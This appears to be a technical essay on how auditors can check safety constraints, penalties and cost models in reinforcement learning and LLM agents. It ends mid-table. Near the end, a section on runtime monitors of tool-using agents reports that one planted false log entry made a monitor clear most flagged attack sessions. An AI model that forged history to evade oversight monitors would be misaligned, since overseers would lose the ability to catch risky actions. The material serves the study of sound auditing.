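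Some systems have no single penalty to test. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each simulated car draws its own collision weight at random between 0 and 1, and the policy receives that weight as an input. The penalty for a collision is the weight multiplied by $1 + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, and the reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is smaller than the reward for one waypoint if the weight is below 0.125, as it is for one car in eight. The designers varied the weights to fill the roads with different kinds of drivers. An auditor of such a policy most needs to know which weight it is given in deployment.

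Even a very short reward function can be hard to read. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. For instance, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

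Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically judged how good each situation was in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. They also found that 68 percent of the experts had fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm or its settings. In separate experiments on thousands of reward functions, changing the learning rate, discount factor or algorithm almost completely changed how the functions ranked from best to worst. A penalty weight's success in last year's training run is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in this year's, even if nobody has changed the reward.

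*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. This is a sensible way to read a penalty weight. If the delivery robot's owner chose the penalty while testing on dry pavements, an auditor can infer little from it about what the owner would want on ice. A list of the test situations would help the auditor about as much as the weight itself.

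### A multiplier is a price

When an algorithm sets the weight, the training log will contain a final multiplier. For the two-route robot this is 0.5, which means that raising the wear limit by one unit would let the robot earn 0.5 more per trip. An auditor can use this figure to see how much the owner would gain by loosening the limit.

As in the 30 percent example, though, an auditor can't infer the limit from the multiplier. The multiplier is 0.5 for every limit between 8 and 14, and zero for every limit above 14, because the robot can then take the hill route every time. A low final value may mean that the limit was loose, or that it was strict and the policy had already learned to keep well within the limit.

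Multipliers from different tasks are not comparable either. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task while in use, with a multiplier that changes from episode to episode. To set the maximum multiplier for each task, the researchers tried eight weights up to 1,000 and chose the largest one before the agent's reward fell to 75 percent or less of what it earned with no penalty. This rule gave a maximum of 1 in a simple grid, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a point-shaped robot. A multiplier of 5 would therefore be half the maximum for the car but a sixth of the maximum for the point robot, even though both had the same range of cost budgets. During a run, the multiplier typically peaked at between 25 and 46 percent of the maximum and then slowly declined, so its value also depends on when an auditor checks it.

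A single multiplier can also hide where a constraint was hard to satisfy. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), the method's multiplier should in theory depend on the state and action, since the constraint may be badly violated in some places and easily met in others. In practice, the method uses one number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but an auditor can't tell from the final number which states required a multiplier that large.

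### A multiplier for every state

A multiplier network goes the other way and assigns a separate penalty weight to each state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, the network learns to match the target

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s)\big),$$

where $\lambda(s)$ is the present weight in state $s$, $F(s)$ estimates the discounted violations still to come, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the weight reacts. (The experiments tolerate an estimate of up to 0.1.) There is no one number to read, so the researchers draw heatmaps, which show the weight at each position for a robot moving at a given velocity.

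For a robot among obstacles, the maps make physical sense. The weights around the obstacles rise with speed because a faster robot needs more room to brake. An older multiplier network rated almost every position as dangerous at high speed. On a circular track, the new network's map was symmetrical for a stationary robot and shifted towards the right-hand boundary when the robot moved east.

Inside the obstacles, however, the weights fell as speed increased. The researchers explain that a fast robot leaves the obstacle sooner and so accumulates fewer violations. This is correct for the quantity the network estimates, but someone who read the map as a measure of danger would conclude that hitting an obstacle fast is safer than hitting it slowly. The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret. If the robot can't avoid further violations from some state, $F(s)$ stays above the tolerance and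 the target keeps rising with every update, so the weight in that state depends partly on how long training lasted.

The paper calls its multipliers well calibrated, but its evidence is heatmaps from two tasks, not a numerical comparison with the true risk. A heatmap also shows only two dimensions at a time. Heatmaps at a few chosen velocities cover much of what matters for a point robot, but an auditor checking a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds would have to pick a few slices to view, and could easily miss one where the multipliers are wrong.

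### Costs learned from experts

Inverse constrained learning infers the cost from expert demonstrations. In the procedure Liu and colleagues describe, the algorithm first trains an agent to maximise a known reward without constraints. It then raises the cost wherever the agent goes but the experts don't, retrains the agent under the new cost, and repeats these two steps until the agent behaves like the experts.

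The auditor has to know the reward because several combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. If the delivery robot's operators go round the school, they may be obeying a rule against driving past it, or they may earn more on the other road. An auditor who assumes the wrong reward can therefore infer a constraint that nobody was following.

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether their method could learn a constraint they already knew. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving away from its starting point, but a hidden rule forbade it to go more than 3 units backwards. The method learned the rule from demonstrations well enough to match the expert's performance. They then transferred the learned constraint to a point robot that had to move in a circle and to a four-legged robot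 with two disabled legs. Both matched expert performance without breaking the rule.

One of the two comparison methods had done just as well on the original robot. After the transfer, both produced no violations, but the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule, even though breaking it ended the episode. Anwar and colleagues infer that these learned constraints forbade far too much. An auditor who saw only good behaviour on the original robot and no violations on the new ones would have missed the error. Finding it requires checking what the constraint allows as well as what it blocks. For the point robot, the researchers also had to restrict the learned constraint to position, because the two robots had little else in common, and that choice already used some knowledge of the hidden rule. Their method assumes a deterministic environment and rules without exceptions.

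A more basic obstacle to recovering the expert's intended rule is that demonstrations can't show whether it forbids only failures or every state from which failure is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, in the ideal case, the algorithm learns the set of states from which failure is inevitable rather than the set of failures. An expert who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is inevitable, so both rules lead to the same best behaviour.

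For the car on the grid, the true rule is "don't hit the wall". A rule learned from demonstrations would be something closer to "don't choose speed 4 with fewer than 10 free cells". The learned rule is more useful to a filter because it already includes the look-ahead, but it is correct only for the stopping distances in the expert's demonstrations. On the wet road, where stopping distances double, the car would need 20 free cells, and the learned rule would let it accelerate into a crash. With better brakes, the same rule would slow the car unnecessarily. The true rule needs no change in either case. For this reason, Qadri and colleagues warn against simply transferring a learned constraint to a machine that responds differently.

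*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a separate cost function with learning a penalty added to the reward, which merges the constraint and its weight into one number. The upper bound on the data needed is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as high for the separate cost, or 10,000 times at a discount factor of 0.99. These are worst-case bounds, so the gap in practice may be much smaller.

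A correction merged into the reward can stop working when conditions change. Suppose the shortcut past the school saves the delivery robot time worth 5 points, and the algorithm has learned a correction of −6. The shortcut scores −1, so the robot avoids it. In another town, the same kind of shortcut saves time worth 8 points, so it scores +2 and the robot drives past the school at closing time. A separate cost with a limit of zero would still rule out the shortcut, however much time it saved. Yue and colleagues prove that differences in reward or in the environment's behaviour can cancel a correction in this way, whereas a transferred cost function keeps the robot safe in the critical situations that the two environments share.

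The last condition is important because their analysis also shows that demonstrations reveal a constraint only where breaking it would have increased reward. If the experts never drove along the canal towpath and had nothing to gain by doing so, the demonstrations give the algorithm no basis for assigning the towpath a cost. When a customer on a houseboat first places an order, driving there would become rewarding, and the learned cost wouldn't discourage it.

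### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Similar questions arise with language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, as judged by a second network fitted to their choices. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, fits a reward model to judgments about which of two answers is more helpful, and a separate cost model to judgments about which is more harmful. A multiplier then keeps the average cost below a limit.

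People also label each answer as harmful or not, and the cost model learns to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Zero therefore marks the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, and no value of a penalty weight has a comparable meaning. An auditor can sample a thousand answers, have people label them, and count how often the cost has the wrong sign. The size of the cost is harder to use, because an answer with a cost of 4 should be more harmful than one with a cost of 2, but not necessarily twice as harmful.

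The limit applies to an average, and because costs can be negative, nine bland answers at −1 each can offset one very harmful answer at +8 under a limit of zero. Training also changes the answers, so the cost model must judge text unlike the examples it learned from. The researchers responded by collecting new judgments over three rounds. A test of the cost model on the first round's answers would be poor evidence about the model that finally went into use.

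### Tools for inspecting a learned reward or cost

The simplest tool is a probe, which is a situation or course of action designed to separate two explanations. To find out what the cost learned from the robot's operators responds to, an auditor can simulate a yellow sign on an empty road, a crowd in a market square, and the school on a holiday afternoon, and read the cost for each. Probing doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it detects only mistakes that somebody thought of.

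Probes can expose flaws in hand-written rewards too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing the results. The researchers graded the trained robots with the hand-written reward supplied with each task. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of that reward, and human raters judged all nine to be moving unnaturally. To test whether the training algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two absurd policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well, which showed that the fault was in the reward.

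In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Watching videos doesn't reliably reveal such problems, because force is invisible. The raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the score at 0.78 on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Only two people did the rating, both of them authors, so the exact correlations deserve little weight, but the force figure doesn't depend on their ratings.

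A second kind of tool compares whole rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a person's preferences agree with those a reward function implies. The person ranks distributions over courses of action as well as single ones, which matters for safety. The reward of 10, 0 and −20 from the start of this section ranks a safe arrival above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, just as a person would. The flaw appears only if the person also compares staying parked with, say, a fleet that crashes on one trip in five. The paper warns that the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences aren't their real ones.

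Other methods calculate a distance between two reward functions without training an agent on either. A well-known one, EPIC, removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a change of scale, and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate over a set of sample steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites an EPIC analysis as further evidence that later rounds of automatic revision mostly adjust coefficients. This kind of analysis could save an auditor from rereading every version in full.

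However, correlation is a poor way to compare rewards when disasters are rare. Two rewards might both assign 10 to success and 0 to parking, but penalize a crash by 20 and 99,990 respectively. If the three outcomes are equally common in the sample, the rewards have a correlation of 0.94. Yet driving scores higher than parking under the first reward if fewer than one trip in three ends in a crash, and under the second only if fewer than one in 10,000 does. If the sample contains no crashes, the two rewards are identical on it.

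An auditor can also fit a simple surrogate to a learned cost, such as a short decision tree with branches like "within 50 metres of the school" and "after three o'clock". People can read and dispute the tree, but the robot still follows the network. A tree that agrees with the network on 99 percent of ordinary trips may be wrong about the unusual trips that matter, so cases where the two disagree are good candidates for probes.

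It is hard to say how many errors these tools would catch. Knox and colleagues' study and the 2026 benchmark report flaws found in existing reward functions, so they don't show how many were missed. A better test would be to plant known errors in a learned cost, such as giving cyclists no weight after dark, and measure what share of them auditors find.

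## Do people read explicit constraints correctly?

Advocates of explicit constraints argue that writing the rule down spares an auditor most of this investigation. A written limit has meaningful units, each concern gets its own rule, and the owner can tighten one limit without changing the others. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this case for video games, where a studio may want a computer-controlled character to do its job in a particular way. In their method, designers state how often a behaviour may occur, and an algorithm finds the weights.

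### Limits stated as frequencies

Each rule in their method has an *indicator cost*, which equals 1 at any step where the agent does the named thing and 0 at every other step. Averaging it over $N$ recorded steps,

$$\tilde J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(s_i,a_i),$$

gives the share of steps on which the behaviour occurred. If the delivery robot drove on grass in 30 of its last 2,000 steps, the average is 1.5 percent, which is over a limit of 1 percent. Every step counts equally, so a reader can't mistake a discounted total for a physical one. The designer also knows before training that any sensible limit lies between 0 and 1. With other kinds of cost, as Roy and colleagues point out, some researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find out what a normal cost was.

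Reversing a rule is also simple, since $1-C$ marks the steps where the behaviour did not occur. With ordinary rewards, turning a penalty into a bonus can have side effects, because an agent may prolong an episode to collect per-step bonuses or end it as soon as it can to avoid per-step penalties.

In the main test, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99 percent of the time. Roy and colleagues first tried penalties, training an agent for every combination of seven weights per rule. The weights ranged from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale. With the marker rule alone, all seven agents kept the rule and many also did the task well. With the marker and lava rules, only 2 of 49 agents managed both. With three rules, none of 343 did.

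The researchers then gave the algorithm limits instead of weights and added rules about speed and jumping. The agent could do the task while keeping any one of the five rules, but when given all five at once, it kept them and failed at the task entirely. The researchers fixed this by making the task a sixth rule, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes. The agent then met every limit and reached the goal. In a much larger game world, a similar set of rules worked after up to 50 million steps of training.

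The 0 out of 343 result may exaggerate the contrast with the penalties, because the search over weights was coarse and those agents trained for 3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the agents with all five rules. The failure with five rules also complicates the idea of changing limits one at a time. An owner can edit one limit without changing the others, but the agent responds to all of them together, so adding one more reasonable rule may produce a robot that breaks nothing but also makes no deliveries.

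Roy and colleagues describe their method as more intuitive than tuning a reward, but they didn't test this on designers or anyone else. Roy includes the work in a later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and concludes there that reward specification has no universal solution.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Reading a rule correctly involves more than knowing what its symbols mean. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot wants it home within ten minutes with a cool motor, and an engineer offers this rule:

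$$G_{[0,600]}(T < 80) \;\land\; F_{[0,600]}(\text{at depot}).$$

This rule is written in *signal temporal logic*, which adds time windows and measured quantities to the operators "always" ($G$) and "eventually" ($F$). It requires the motor to stay below 80°C for 600 seconds and the robot to be at the depot at some moment in that time. The owner might well approve it. But the robot starts at the depot, so it meets the second condition before it moves, and the rule then allows it to leave and never return.

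Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults questions of this kind. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed experts in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics. Each person saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a rule. To win, the blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the red players, who never moved. Participants had to say whether the rule was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether it allowed blue to lose.

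Accuracy averaged 45 percent across participants, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33 percent. But half the rules were valid, so a participant who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50 percent, above the average.

Participants approved rules more often than not, both when the rule was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. This is a serious problem for auditing, because an auditor's job is to find the rules that permit a failure. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

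Participants' confidence was little help in spotting their errors. On average, they were about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity was only weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28).

The format made no significant difference either. Some questions showed the formula, some an indented English version, and some a decision tree. People preferred the English but didn't answer more accurately with it. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made systems interpretable. Only three cited any social science in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

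The game was unfamiliar, the training was short and a wrong answer cost the participant only 67 cents, so the 45 percent accuracy is not an estimate for professional auditors, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that it is. The study is evidence against the claim that explicit rules are easy to check, but it had no group that read penalties, so it can't show whether rules are easier to check than penalties. In the food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues, more than half of the experts wrote a faulty reward even though it had only four numbers, but writing a reward is a different task from judging a rule.

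### "Until", "always" and "exactly once"

People also make the simpler mistake of misunderstanding what a formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* after a robotics talk where the speaker made an error while introducing temporal logic and nobody in the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. The table gives the share of wrong answers in the three later rounds of the survey.

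| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put an English sentence into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing was harder than reading, which matters because a monitor will faithfully enforce whatever the author wrote.

Many of the reading errors concerned "until". The deletion rule from earlier, $\neg\text{delete}\;W\;\text{approve}$, uses the weak "until", $W$, which doesn't require approval ever to come. The standard operator, $U$, requires it to come eventually. An agent that never deletes anything and never receives approval satisfies the rule with $W$ but violates it with $U$. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 confused the two operators.

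When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without it, "if the agent deletes a file, it reports next" applies only to the first step of the session, so from the second step on the agent may delete files without reporting it. In every round, every writing question had at least one answer with this kind of omission.

A subtler error came up when participants had to write that a red light is on in exactly one state. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students wrote something equivalent to

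$$F(\text{red} \land X\,G\,\neg\text{red}),$$

which means that at some point the light is on and stays off afterwards. The light may have flashed any number of times before that. If an owner used the same pattern to say that the robot may enter the school's street exactly once, the robot could enter it five times and comply.

Greenman and colleagues gave participants no tool for testing what their formulas meant, and they acknowledge that one might have reduced the errors. They also warn that a tool won't catch a misunderstanding that is built into both the system and the formula.

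### Would single-step limits be easier?

The rules in both studies described sequences of events, so neither study shows that people misread a single-step limit such as "torque at most 12 newton-metres". No published study seems to have compared how well people read the same safety concern when it is written as a single-step limit and as a rule over many steps.

The closest evidence is about the operator for "at the next step". In 2021, 95 percent of the students avoided the commonly feared mistake of thinking that it also restricts the present step, and in 2022 all of them did. When translating formulas into English, students put a next-step condition at the wrong step in 16 answers across the three rounds and misread "until" in 34. These counts aren't error rates, because the questions didn't use the operators equally often. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace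 Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), also names a misconception about the next-step operator, "Spreading X", so even a one-step operator can be misunderstood.

A plain torque limit avoids most of these problems because it needs neither "until" nor "eventually". It does need "always", the word people most often forgot, but a filter that runs before every action supplies it automatically. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of a rule's length or nesting on accuracy, but their shortest rule had 17 symbols and a torque limit has about three, so the finding may not apply to torque limits. My guess is that people would read a torque limit more accurately than the rules in that study.

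Judging whether a short limit is good enough takes more reasoning than applying it. For the car on the grid, anyone can read the rule "speed 3 is allowed with at least 5 free cells" and check a log against it. To reject the rule, an auditor has to work out that the car needs 6 cells to stop, just as the participants had to work through possible plans for the blue team.

### Practice, displays and counterexamples

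People might do better if they had to think harder. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, using a simpler game and 55 participants. One group judged the rules as before. A second had to support each answer with example routes, either three that met the rule and won or one that met the rule and lost. A third did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the rule.

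The groups scored 62, 66 and 67 percent, and the differences were not significant. The higher scores don't mean that people did better than in the earlier study, because this time there were two answers to choose from and guessing would score 50 percent. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

The routes participants drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. When a rule was bad, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three winning routes don't guarantee that a fourth will win. One participant described a better approach of imagining that the robot was trying to lose.

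A computer can take over that search. For the depot rule, a program could look for varied trips that satisfy the formula and show the owner one in which the robot leaves and doesn't return. The owner would then only have to recognise that the trip is wrong, not deduce that it is possible. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns dangerous driving situations from an international standard into formulas, describes a tool called STL Debugger that generates such examples. A user writes a formula, looks at the examples, often discovers that the formula doesn't mean what they intended, and revises it. The tool's designers found it useful for people trained in logic, including themselves. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many errors the tool catches.

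Some evidence suggests that people can choose a formula from examples without being able to read it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows example sequences to people with almost no knowledge of temporal logic. They say which sequences should count as acceptable, and their answers narrow down a list of candidate formulas. The median number of sequences they had to classify ranged from 8 to 13. The method can only choose among the listed formulas, so classifying examples can't restore a condition that every candidate omits.

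Training may also help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tutor that adapts its exercises to the learner's mistakes. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors and lawyers, who are practiced at finding ways to break rules, might make better checkers than people trained to write formulas. They also propose asking readers which of several rules is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one they are shown. Neither proposal has yet been tested directly.

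*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) tested whether better layout makes constraints easier to read. It arranged rules for a block-sorting robot in a hierarchy and asked 25 people with a technical education to read them. Participants answered faster and more accurately than with ordinary formulas, but the analysis excluded people who scored poorly, on the grounds that they didn't understand temporal logic. The layout may therefore help people who already read the notation reasonably well, but the study provides little evidence about anyone else.

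### Explaining why an agent chose the safe action

A designer can show people how the agent weighs safety against its task instead of showing them the rule. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 people, who watched videos of a simulated agent trying to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. One group saw estimates of future reward and risk at particular moments, another saw a graph summarising the agent's behaviour, and a third saw both. They then predicted what the agent would do in a dangerous state, explained why, and judged whether it would reach the goal safely.

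With the graph and risk estimates together, people answered 77 percent of the questions correctly for agents with a safety mechanism and 60 percent for agents without one. With the graph alone, people also answered 60 percent correctly for agents without a safety mechanism, so adding the risk estimates made no difference for the agents where an auditor would most want help.

The study also bears on whether a constraint is easier to understand when the designer keeps it separate from the reward. Two of the protected agents had a separate policy for safety, and the third had learned the task and safety together. This is the share of correct answers for each:

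| Display | Separate policy (AdvExRL) | Separate policy (RRL-MF) | Trained together (SQRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 74.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Graph only | 80.0% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| Both | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that separation helps, but the middle row doesn't fit this, though the other two do. The 40.2 may be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives an average of 73.7 percent for the graph across the three agents, which would require about 68. Even 68 is below the result for the agent trained on both together. Each cell comes from only 30 people, so a difference of 7 or 9 points could easily be due to chance.

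Another problem is that the graphs matched the actions of the three protected agents only 32 to 34 percent of the time, so someone could read a graph perfectly and still be wrong about the agent.

### Rules in ordinary language

If formulas are hard to read, the owner might prefer to write the rule in English and have a machine interpret it. Yang, Hu and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020). They paid crowdworkers to write more than 3,000 constraints for simulated worlds. Some set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance from a hazard or banned an action once the agent had done something else, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

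The system has two parts. An interpreter reads the sentence, marks the forbidden cells on a map of the agent's surroundings, and outputs the number of violations the sentence allows. A policy then uses the map and the number to choose actions. This design helps auditors because anyone can compare the marked cells with the sentence. It also let the agent apply the same interpretation of the rules when the rewards changed. In new tasks, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives tested and broke the rules up to 1.8 times less.

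The interpreter needed an extra memory of where the agent had been to handle rules about order. Yang and colleagues list complex wording and tasks that require memory or planning among the cases that remained difficult. Rules that covered more steps were harder to handle, at least for this interpreter. The system predates modern language models, which should interpret the sentences far better.

Current systems often translate the sentence into temporal logic. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner that builds its behaviour directly from the translated formula. The plan is correct by construction, provided that the system has translated the sentence correctly, identified the right objects, and accurately modelled what the robot's actions do. Someone still has to check whether the formula and the list of objects match the request, and the participants in these studies did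 poorly at checking formulas.

English can also be ambiguous. When Greenman and colleagues wrote that a blue light "will turn on", they meant that it would be on now or later. Some students wrote a formula that required the light to be off first and then come on, and the researchers accepted this as a reasonable reading. A translator has to choose one of these meanings, and an owner who sees only the English sentence won't know which one the translator chose.

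*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) address translation errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to control how often a system is wrong. The guarantee normally covers an average over many sentences similar to the examples. If 95 percent of translations are guaranteed to be correct, a company with 200 rules should still expect about ten wrong ones, and it can't tell from the guarantee which ones they are.

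## What records and tests show that a constraint was kept?

An owner who understands a rule still has to check whether the robot follows it. That check may require one line of the log or records of thousands of trips, depending mainly on the type of limit.

### How many trips does it take?

| Limit | What can show a breach | What can show that recorded trips complied |
|---|---|---|
| The motor never exceeds 80°C | One log entry | Every entry |
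| No trip causes more than 10 units of wear | One trip, added up from its start | Every trip in full |
| The agent deletes nothing before approval | One session up to the deletion | Every session in full |
| Wear averages at most 10 units per trip | Many trips | Many trips |
| Fewer than one trip in 1,000 includes overheating | Several failures over many trips | Thousands of trips |

A complete log is enough to determine whether the first three limits were kept on past trips. Completeness is hard to achieve, because a logger that records the temperature every ten seconds can miss a three-second peak. The last two limits describe the policy, and any set of trips is only a sample of what the policy does. Past trips are also only a sample when the owner asks whether any of the limits will be kept next year.

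Suppose the owner tolerates overheating on fewer than one trip in 1,000. A robot that overheats at exactly that rate has a chance of $0.999^n$ of completing $n$ trips without a failure. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5 percent, so that a robot at the limit or worse would rarely pass:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

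The auditor therefore needs 2,995 trips without a failure to support the limit at 95 percent confidence. At ten minutes each, that is about 500 hours of driving. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,740 trips. The auditor also has to fix the number of trips and allowed failures in advance, because someone who keeps adding trips until the result looks good will pass too many robots that exceed the limit.

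The test also often fails robots that keep within the limit. A robot that overheats on only one trip in 3,000 has a 37 percent chance of passing, and to have a 90 percent chance, a robot must overheat on no more than about one trip in 28,000. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a robot breaks the limit. A robot exactly at the limit would overheat on an average of three trips in 2,995, and on seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. Overheating on seven trips is therefore good evidence of a breach, but overheating on one to six doesn't settle whether the robot breaks the limit.

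For an average, the number of trips depends on how widely costs can vary. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees with confidence $1-\delta$ that the true average is at most $\epsilon$ above the measured one, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

If costs range from 0 to 100, the margin is 1 and the confidence level is 95 percent, this comes to 14,979 episodes. A measured average cost of 9 would then support the claim that the true average is within a limit of 10. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take a hundred times as many episodes.

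Auditing the two-route robot takes far fewer episodes. Its wear is always 8 or 14, so the range is 6 and 54 trips are enough, as long as the auditor has good reason to believe that no trip can cause more than 14. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of costs. Other formulas need fewer episodes because they estimate the variation from the data, but they can be badly wrong when large costs are rare. Policy B has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 on average and no cost otherwise, so there is a 37 percent chance that 100 episodes will show no cost. The estimated average and variation would then both be zero.

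These numbers hold only if episodes are independent and conditions stay the same. If the robot makes its 2,995 trips in 30 days and overheats only in hot weather, the auditor has closer to 30 observations than 2,995. Thirty days without a failure support only the claim that fewer than about one day in ten is dangerous. Retraining the policy, replacing the motor or moving to a hillier town restarts the count. These assumptions also fail when people deliberately look for weaknesses, because they will repeat whatever works.

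### Logs without approvals

A large number of sessions doesn't help if the log leaves out what the rule is about. In October 2026, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured this problem for language-model agents. Without running any agents, the researchers checked recorded sessions from three public collections of safety tests using MonPoly, an existing program that compares logs with temporal-logic rules.

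They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. Each rule has the same form as the earlier deletion rule, $\neg\text{risky}\;W\;\text{approve}$.

| Collection | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
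| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

These rules depend on what happened earlier in a session, but the results mostly don't test that. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions contained an explicit approval, and only six in STAC and two in R-Judge did. Because approvals were so rare, the monitor flagged nearly every action of a risky type, and the researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves sending money, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless sessions.

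None of the collections recorded real timestamps, changes of state, or whether an action could be undone. The researchers therefore could not use them to check a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old", and had to write their own logs to test such rules.

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. The user has no chance to approve anything, so a better program for reading the logs wouldn't find the missing approvals. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 customer-service sessions from another collection, τ-bench, where users send about seven messages on average. In 52.5 percent of these sessions, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed any data. But none of the agent's 26 tools recorded approvals, so the permission appeared only in the conversation, and a monitor would need a separate way to interpret it.

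A rule can use earlier history if the log contains it. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. It raised 6 false alarms in 25 harmless sessions, compared with 11 when every unapproved transfer was flagged, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. Across 700 harmless banking sessions from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

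However, that history can be forged. The researchers planted one false account entry in each of 403 sessions that the payee rule had flagged, and the monitor then cleared 94 percent of those sessions. A stricter version, which accepted an entry only if it answered a lookup that the agent had made, cleared none. The two versions gave identical results on the original logs, so an auditor who tests only with unforged records can't tell which one is installed. Even the stricter version wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the tool that answers the lookup.

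The researchers propose that every log entry have twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. They add that the approval field will stay empty if the agent never has to ask anyone for approval.

The evidence comes from public test collections, and a company's own logs may be more complete. The study measured what a monitor would flag in a recorded session, so it doesn't show how a live agent would behave after a filter stopped it.

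### What has to work behind the limit

Even with a complete log, "never above 80°C" depends on at least four things that the rule doesn't mention.

| Part | What the auditor should ask | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
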